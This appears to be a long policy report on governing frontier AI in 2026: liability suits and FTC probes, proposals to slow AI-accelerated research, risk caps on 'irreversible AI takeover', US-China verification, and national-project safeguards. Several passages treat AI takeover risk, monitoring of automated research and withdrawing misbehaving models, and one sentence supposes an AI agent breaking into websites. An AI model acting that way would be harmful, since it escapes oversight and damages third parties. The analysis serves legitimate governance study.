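American courts have not yet decided how far AI developers are liable. In February 2026 a California court grouped together twelve cases against OpenAI, most of them about suicide, delusions or other psychological harm. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists the main open questions:

- Is a chatbot a product, which product-liability law covers, or a service, as OpenAI argues?
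- Does Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from claims over what their users post, also protect a company whose model writes the text?
- Does the First Amendment protect a model's answers?
- What counts as a defective design in a language model?

A federal judge let similar claims against Character.AI go ahead in 2025. According to National Law Review, the ruling treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left that question open. The case settled before any court resolved it.

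States are also suing. On 1 June, Florida accused OpenAI and Altman of negligence and also pleaded strict liability, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that these states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and endangering children, and they complain about its hacking agents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

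Such cases can be expensive. Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims about social media and teenagers. The same month, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for teenagers, and the lawsuits may well have encouraged it. But most of the suits concern harm to a company's own users, which the company already has some reason to prevent because it fears bad publicity. They are therefore weak evidence about how liability would affect the developer of a model that mainly endangered strangers.

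The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had not said at that point whether it had found any violation. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported. The FTC enforces federal consumer-protection law, which bars unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that exaggerated its safety testing could face FTC action even if nobody was hurt. A first case of this kind usually ends in an order to change the practice, with fines if the company disobeys.

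Congress may make the law stricter. On 30 September, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Suing before a disaster is much harder than suing after one. Lawyers who discussed preemptive suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful, and federal courts normally hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or are about to. State attorneys general have more freedom under their states' laws. Arkansas has asked a court to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and its work on self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. If the court agreed, a state judge would set the pace of a frontier developer,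 probably with less technical help than a federal regulator would have.

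## Limits on how fast models may improve, and the problem of rival countries

Rules on release do not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor. If every new model speeds up research on the next one, the model officials review may already be well behind the one the company's researchers use.

The warning time could be short. In Gan's model of the race, AI systems at the end of the takeoff period do research ten times as fast as those at the start, given the same computing power. Racing labs therefore need about 15 months for the first half of the progress and only 3 months for the second. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months, which are no longer than the gap between the quarterly risk summaries that the FRONTIER Act would require.

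This argument depends on AI research speeding up, which is uncertain. IFP cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with about as much time managed 23 per cent. But even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, for instance if companies run short of good data. IFP would therefore set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company would have to move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses for existing models only if it reached one of these thresholds. Progress under such a rule could still be much faster than today.

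### Four ways to limit the pace

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, a week after the AI employees' open letter. The paper describes four ways for a government to slow research inside companies. Its authors are confident that strict limits would be right once a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. Their median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits would do good today.

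| Option | What auditors measure | Who checks | How a firm could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether all computing power serves outside customers or stands idle | Auditors inside the company, or whistleblowers backed by harsh penalties | Generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards |
| Minimum shares | Whether 70% of computing power serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | The same auditors, and anyone who reads the published research | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
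| Older models only | Whether every model that helps with AI research finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors who can see what the company's models are doing | Pass off research on stronger models as exempt testing or safety work |
| Risk cap | The estimated chance that the company causes an irreversible AI takeover in a coming period | Several outside assessors with an employee's access | Press the assessors to lower their estimates |

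A pause is the easiest limit to start, and the authors think the government could impose one with almost no preparation. They see it as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume. No frontier training would happen during the pause, although human engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

Research would also go faster after a pause, because companies would keep buying chips during it. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. By his formulas, labs that paused for the first year and then went back to full speed would need about 11 more months to finish the takeoff period, instead of 18 months without a pause. The year's pause would therefore delay the end of the period by only about 5 months.

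Minimum shares let companies keep most of their revenue. But safety research is hard to tell from research that makes models more capable, since most projects do some of both. The AI Futures Project would avoid having to separate them by making companies publish all the results of the safety share and nearly all the code. A company that used the share to make its models more capable would bear the whole cost and then have to give the discovery to its competitors. But a company that must publish its code may keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the details worked. It would also forbid companies to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, which would close the loophole in the table.

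The two minimums leave 5 per cent of computing power for making models more capable. The projection assumes that the published safety research helps capability as much as another 5 per cent would. It shows fixed shares gaining most of their time while models are still fairly weak. Gan's formulas give the same pattern. Cutting research from 50 to 10 per cent of computing power stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 28, but about 9 of the 10 extra months come in the first half of the progress and less than one in the dangerous second half.

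Restricting research to older models has the opposite pattern, with projected progress faster than under minimum shares at first and slower later. The rule has little effect if AI is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as a new one. People who doubt that research will speed up therefore have little reason to object. The public would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for AI research. The researchers' wait would be far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has promised to try.

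The paper rates a cap on assessed risk as the best of the four options if officials can make it work. Several assessors would each estimate a company's risk, and the government would average their figures, using the same weights for every company. A company over the limit could slow down, withdraw a misbehaving model, or switch to a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. The other three options give it no credit for the last two.

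The cap is also the easiest rule to abuse, because it depends on an assessor's judgement and nobody can prove that the judgement was biased. By comparison, anyone can check whether two companies had to meet the same share of computing power. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, it is easy to imagine officials pressuring assessors to punish one company, so a government with few experts and hostility towards particular companies would do better with the cruder rules.

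### The arithmetic of a 1 per cent cap

The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping the risk of a takeover at about 1 per cent per company per month. With three companies, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99³, or 97 per cent, over one month and 0.99⁵¹, or 60 per cent, over 17 months. The total risk is therefore 40 per cent, which is the level the project hopes for. If companies go at full speed for 18 months, the total risk is 75 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent per company per month.

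| Length of the takeoff period | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Average risk per company per month that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 40% | 1.0% |
| 18 months, with no slowdown | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months, with a year's delay | 60% | 0.57% |

The example does not quite fit the authors' other assumptions. At 1 per cent a month, the total stays near 40 per cent only if the takeoff period lasts about as long as it would with no rules. But the authors want the cap to slow development, and they think the United States could afford about a year of delay. To keep the total near 40 per cent over 30 months, the average would have to fall to 0.57 per cent a month. The authors call their figure a rough average and would set the monthly maximum higher because the late months are more dangerous, but the average would still have to fall. The total also rises with the number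 of companies. Five companies at 1 per cent each would reach 57 per cent in 17 months, so it would make more sense to cap the whole industry's risk and divide it among the companies.

In practice, no assessor could tell a 0.57 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that has never happened. The paper itself calls the threshold enormously high. The FAA allows an aircraft at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, so a plane that flew non-stop for a month would run a risk of less than 1 in a million.

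Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a government could promise both a monthly cap on risk and a limit on delay. Under the delay limit, no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so the takeoff period lasts at most 30 months. A cap of about 1.6 per cent per company per month, which is higher than the AI Futures Project's figure, would use up exactly those 12 months. It would have no effect for the first 13 months, because the risk stays below it even at full speed. The cap limits how fast risk accumulates but not the total. If three labs stayed exactly at the cap from month 13 to month 30, those 17 months alone would carry a 56 per cent chance of catastrophe.

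Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Without any protection, the final model in Gan's scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If labs put all their computing power into safety, and safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, each halving takes 2.9 months and reaching the cap takes 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as those figures imply, reaching the cap takes more than 30 months, and no rule would allow the government to keep both promises.

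Gan suggests that labs spend the first year on safety research alone and then develop models on the usual schedule. By then they would have four times as many chips, so they could keep to that schedule with 12.5 per cent of their computing power instead of 50 and use the rest for safety research. Under this plan, both promises are kept if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the remaining chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

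But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and companies with no revenue would probably go bankrupt long before then. If safety research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning are enough, and customers lose only 4.1 per cent of the value of five years of service. All these figures start from the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent. Gan notes that the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, and at that level of danger a year without new models is much harder to justify.

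### China's distance from the frontier

The most common objection to any of these limits is that China might not adopt them. If the United States slowed down alone, a Chinese company could build the most capable AI first, perhaps with less care, and Americans would have given up their lead without getting safer AI.

How soon that could happen depends on how far behind China is. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months. Epoch AI found that open models were 4 months behind the best closed ones (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this gap is a rough measure of China's position, though it leaves out models that companies keep to themselves.

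Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind, which at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than the less than 8 months it would take at its initial speed, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

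A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too, but only temporarily. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models, so the follower would eventually overtake a leader that stayed slow. With as many chips as the leader, the follower in Gan's analysis would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

Theft could remove the lead much sooner. If a spy copied the weights of the best American model, China could use that model the same day, provided it had the chips. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. If that is right, racing ahead may mostly give China a better model to steal, and a company that slowed down while it improved its security might end up with a larger lead.

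The timing of a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project wants the most delay to come late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous but also most useful for safety research. In Gan's model, a risk cap and a rule against using new models for research both delay progress most in that period, and they lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the follower keeps racing, these two policies raise the world's overall chance of catastrophe, because the follower catches up just when models are most capable. Minimum shares avoid this problem by spreading the delay more evenly. So the risk cap, which the AI Futures Project prefers, may be a poor choice for a country acting alone.

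American officials mostly want to extend their country's lead over China rather than use it to slow down. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. IFP also recommends tighter chip controls, and measures against distillation and the theft of weights, to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research. A larger lead makes a slowdown safer, but that helps only if the government is willing to slow down.

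Chip controls could also make an agreement easier or harder to reach. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh points out that a country has more reason to seek a deal if it expects to lose the race, and less if it expects to win. He is unsure which effect is stronger, and therefore whether chip controls do good.

Some writers doubt that the United States and China are in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the race a narrative that has taken hold in the United States in recent years. If China is not trying to build superintelligence, a slowdown harms the United States less than critics of a slowdown fear. But Chinese companies a few months behind the frontier would still benefit from an American pause, whatever their government intends.

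### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement with China could gain much more time than the year or so the United States has on its own. The two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about slowing it down.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

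Both governments said the next round would take place by the end of November. Early that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As far as press accounts show, neither government had announced by early December that the round had taken place.

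Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the meeting mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. Asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In the same week he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

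The US and Chinese leaders expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their armed forces were also talking more often, and spent two days in early November discussing how to communicate in a crisis, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Frequent contact makes an agreement on AI more likely, but an agreement to limit AI development would go much further than anything the two sides have announced.

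Even the warning channel needs work before it can operate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and each would probably need technical staff to handle them. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one reason to use the channel. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, so the US government might first hear of an incident from the victim.

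Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits.

### How each country could check the other

A joint slowdown would work only if each country could tell whether the other was keeping to it. Marsh describes how a country could cheat by hiding chips from the inspectors or by secretly using declared chips for training.

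He proposes a register of where every powerful AI chip is and who owns it, to guard against hidden chips. American intelligence agencies could start one without China's help, because the size and heat of large data centres make them hard to hide. The register would get harder to complete every year, as the world's stock of chips grows and China makes more of its own. A good first step would be for the United States and China to tell each other where their largest data centres are. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes this too, along with regular updates on what each country's unreleased models can do.

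Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Marsh proposes modifying data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Engineers still have to develop equipment that does this reliably, and he estimates that installing and checking it would take a few thousand vetted specialists. If two countries agreed to slow down before the equipment was ready, each might have to switch off most of its chips, according to the AI Futures Project. That would be extremely expensive, and companies would fight it. IFP therefore wants CAISI and the industry to build a trial data centre that outsiders can fully verify, and to use the talks with China to prepare for inspections.

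Inspection would also have to keep improving, because a pause gets harder to police the longer it lasts. In Gan's model, both countries stop making their models more capable but keep buying chips. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to catch the leader, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. After two years, the follower would have enough additional chips to catch up in less than 6 months. Each country then has to monitor the other more closely, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

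| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also commit to safety research that the other can check | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

These figures depend on what Gan assumes each country gains from cooperating, and they include only the money spent on monitoring. Inspectors would also see secrets that a government might not want to reveal for any amount of money.

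The AI Futures Project's longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China pause development for five years, from 2035 to 2040. An agreement would not last that long under any of the conditions in the table. The countries could make it last longer by also limiting how many new chips they install, because the growing stock of chips makes a secret restart so quick.

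## State ownership and a single national project

Every limit on pace described so far leaves the companies privately owned, so officials have to check what the companies are doing. A government could instead own the leading developers, direct their work or merge them into one project.

### Four routes to state control

| Route | Legal power it needs | Who would decide on deployment |
|---|---|---|
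| Buying shares | The company's consent, or a law that makes it hand them over | The company's managers, unless the state's shares carry enough votes or a veto |
| Directing production | The Defense Production Act | The company, once it has filled the government's orders |
| A government-run project | Legislation and a very large budget | The president, or a board that Congress creates |
| A partnership with allies and companies | Agreements with both, plus money from Congress | Mainly the US government, after consulting its partners |

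A shareholding can give a government a lot of power or almost none. The US government's stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel came without a seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in OpenAI with a veto over releases would work like a licensing law for one company.

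Taking over an unwilling company is much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Even if Congress authorised a seizure, the Constitution would require fair payment, and OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers nationalisation very unlikely for these reasons, and because the US government has had little practice at it for decades.

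The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. It also gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce goods and services. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that officials might use this power to reserve so many chips for a government project that no private company could train a frontier model. Whether they could do so without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed. The act is also better suited to obtaining a model than to holding one back.

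The usual example of a government-run project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. But as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, the government started the atomic project itself. A national AI project would have to take over staff, chips and models that private companies already have.

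The White House compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission mostly gives scientists AI tools. The government has committed more than $5 billion to it, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. That is about 1 per cent of the $517 billion that Anthropic may have committed to computing power in eleven months.

### Government stakes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the money went to Intel. As far as press accounts show, the government had not bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, though it had discussed doing so.

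In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a public fund take half of each big AI company. *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) reports that officials had also held early talks with AI companies, including OpenAI, about voluntarily giving the government shares. President Trump said he would look into it. In July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give up 5 per cent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks. When asked in October about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

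Other governments have also moved toward owning stakes in AI companies. The state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar joined a funding round for Anthropic in September 2025. Kalash (2026) reports in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that India's government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

Most of these plans are about sharing profits, and small stakes could make the government a worse regulator. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion. A safety delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $7 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government in this position to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

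A large stake in every company could have a better effect. In the two-firm example, the firms can expect a combined 94 if both are careful, 70 if one goes fast and 40 if both do. A fund that owned half of each would earn the same whichever firm won, so it would want both to be careful. Sanders's plan might therefore slow the race without merging any companies, provided that the fund's shares carried votes and the fund used them to make the firms careful.

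### One project instead of several

Nationalisation has supporters outside the left. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think it very likely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

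The main safety argument for a single project is that it would end the race between American companies. The government could set one list of dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and no careless domestic rival would profit from the delay. A government also has more reason than a company to care about harm to third parties, since many of them are its voters.

But the race with other countries would continue, and it might become more hostile. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk of disaster only from 45 to 42 per cent if all the teams know one another's capabilities. On these figures, merging the companies would hardly reduce the danger if it turned a commercial race into a contest between two hostile states. If no team knew any team's capabilities, including its own, the same change would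 cut the risk from 20 per cent to zero.

The Manhattan Project is a warning about projects founded to beat a rival. The United States began it because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having one, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The United States was still at war with Japan, so its leaders had other reasons to continue. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several participants later concluded that misjudging German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks, including a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

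*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, compares a national project with lightly regulated companies.

| Danger | Lightly regulated companies | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| A lasting bad regime | Medium | High |

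These ratings are judgements, and the institute favours an international halt over both options. Even so, they suggest that a national project could keep dangerous models away from criminals, but that centralising the work would not by itself produce a way to control a very capable AI.

### Protection against theft

The research organisation RAND grades the security of AI developers from 1 to 5, and only the top two levels are meant to keep out a determined government. In 2024 no company had reached level 3, according to Belfield. A state project could investigate researchers' finances and foreign contacts, ban their phones and make them work in windowless secure rooms. Companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily, because it would slow their research and drive away staff.

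The risk of theft is a good argument for security rules but a weaker one for state ownership, because the government could require the same protection at private companies and help pay for it. Putting all the best models in one project would also make a single theft more damaging. Despite the Manhattan Project's strict security, Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949.

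### Accountability and the concentration of power

A state project would in principle answer to elected officials, but secrecy can prevent this. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress and from Vice President Harry Truman, who learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet intelligence had by then known about the project for years. A panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but its advice was not binding, and many other scientists on the project disagreed with it.

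An AI project that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be harder to hide, but the government could still classify its test results. Outside researchers would then be less likely to find flaws the way a customer's researcher did with Fable. Elections might also come too late for voters to influence the project, since Gan's 18-month takeoff period is less than half a presidential term.

At present, a government that wants to use the best AI against its own citizens needs a company's cooperation. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company. In a national project, only the government's own staff could object. Defenders of the Pentagon reply that nobody elected Anthropic. This objection is fair for ordinary military decisions, but weaker when a government might use AI to escape voters' control. Autocrats have always needed soldiers, police officers and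 clerks, some of whom refuse orders, and capable AI could replace many of them.

Private control is also concentrated. Belfield points out that only four or five technology giants and their partners could train frontier models in 2024. Moving to a single national project would still remove the remaining alternatives.

### A partnership among allies

Belfield's own proposal tries to avoid these problems by sharing the project among the United States, allied democracies and leading companies. He compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies contributed money and private contractors did the work. It would grow in stages:

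1. The governments agree on funding and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership trains a frontier model in a heavily guarded data centre, probably in the United States.
3. If that goes well, it builds a larger data centre for each new generation of models, about every one to two years.
4. Chip makers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to it. Private companies could still train smaller models, so no law would have to ban them from frontier training.

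Users could reach a finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each member country.

With its allies' help, the United States would gain money and access to things it lacks, such as Dutch chip-making equipment and Taiwanese factories. It would also have a larger lead, and so more time for safety work. China might feel less threatened, because an American president could not easily persuade so many partners to join a surprise attack.

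| | Private companies | US project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard for its leaders to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The rankings are Belfield's judgements, and they depend on allies having real influence. He expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies entitled to be consulted and to leave. Leaving would be a weak threat once the Americans had the model. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

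Companies in a partnership may also want the race to continue. Adam Tooze, a historian and Financial Times columnist, notes that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race up to 1996. Much of this went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep officials in Washington alarmed.

### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

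- **Reporting.** Technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly, and can dissent anonymously through a representative.
- **Pauses.** Any worried employee can stop a training run at once, but longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people.
- **A board.** Civilian experts decide whether it is safe to train or use a model.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether staff follow the rules, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
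- **Intelligence and crisis planning.** A separate office tracks foreign progress, so that the people building the AI can't exaggerate it to justify going faster.
- **Verification.** A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board restricts how far AI may speed up the work. If research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to oversee it.

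Before the project trained a new model, used it internally or gave it access to more systems, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board could approve each step only by a supermajority. If an employee then stopped the training, the project might have to justify the pause to its auditors within an hour and to the board within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could let training resume.

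This is stricter than anything the companies have promised. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so following the rules would probably mean long pauses. A president who had founded the project to beat China would be under great pressure to change the rules.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already tried making a government agency responsible for the safety of facilities it owned. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over from the Manhattan Project, and the commission owned the country's nuclear weapons plants. From 1954 it also had to promote private nuclear power and regulate its safety.

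These duties conflicted. In 1965 the commission's experts estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, up from 3,400 in a 1957 study. The commission did not release the new figure until 1973. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some scientists from its own laboratories questioned the emergency cooling systems of reactors it was licensing. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation of civilian reactors to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

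No accident at a commercial American reactor killed a member of the public while the Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the industry, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island happened five years after Congress split up the commission. An independent regulator does not guarantee safety, but it has less reason to hide bad news about reactors because it does not have to promote them.

The weapons plants are a closer comparison for a national AI project, because the state owned them and kept their work secret. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986. The 1974 reform left the plants' owner in charge of most of their safety. Congress did not create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them until 1988. The Energy Department, which now owns the plants,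 must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them.

Hastings-Woodhouse would choose the AI board's members in much the same way, but would make the board's decisions binding. The president would nominate experts, the Senate would confirm them, and at most three of the five could come from one party. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar rules and binding powers, yet in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, four years before Hanson's term was due to end. If a president could dismiss the AI board's members in the same way, he could replace any who refused to approve a model.
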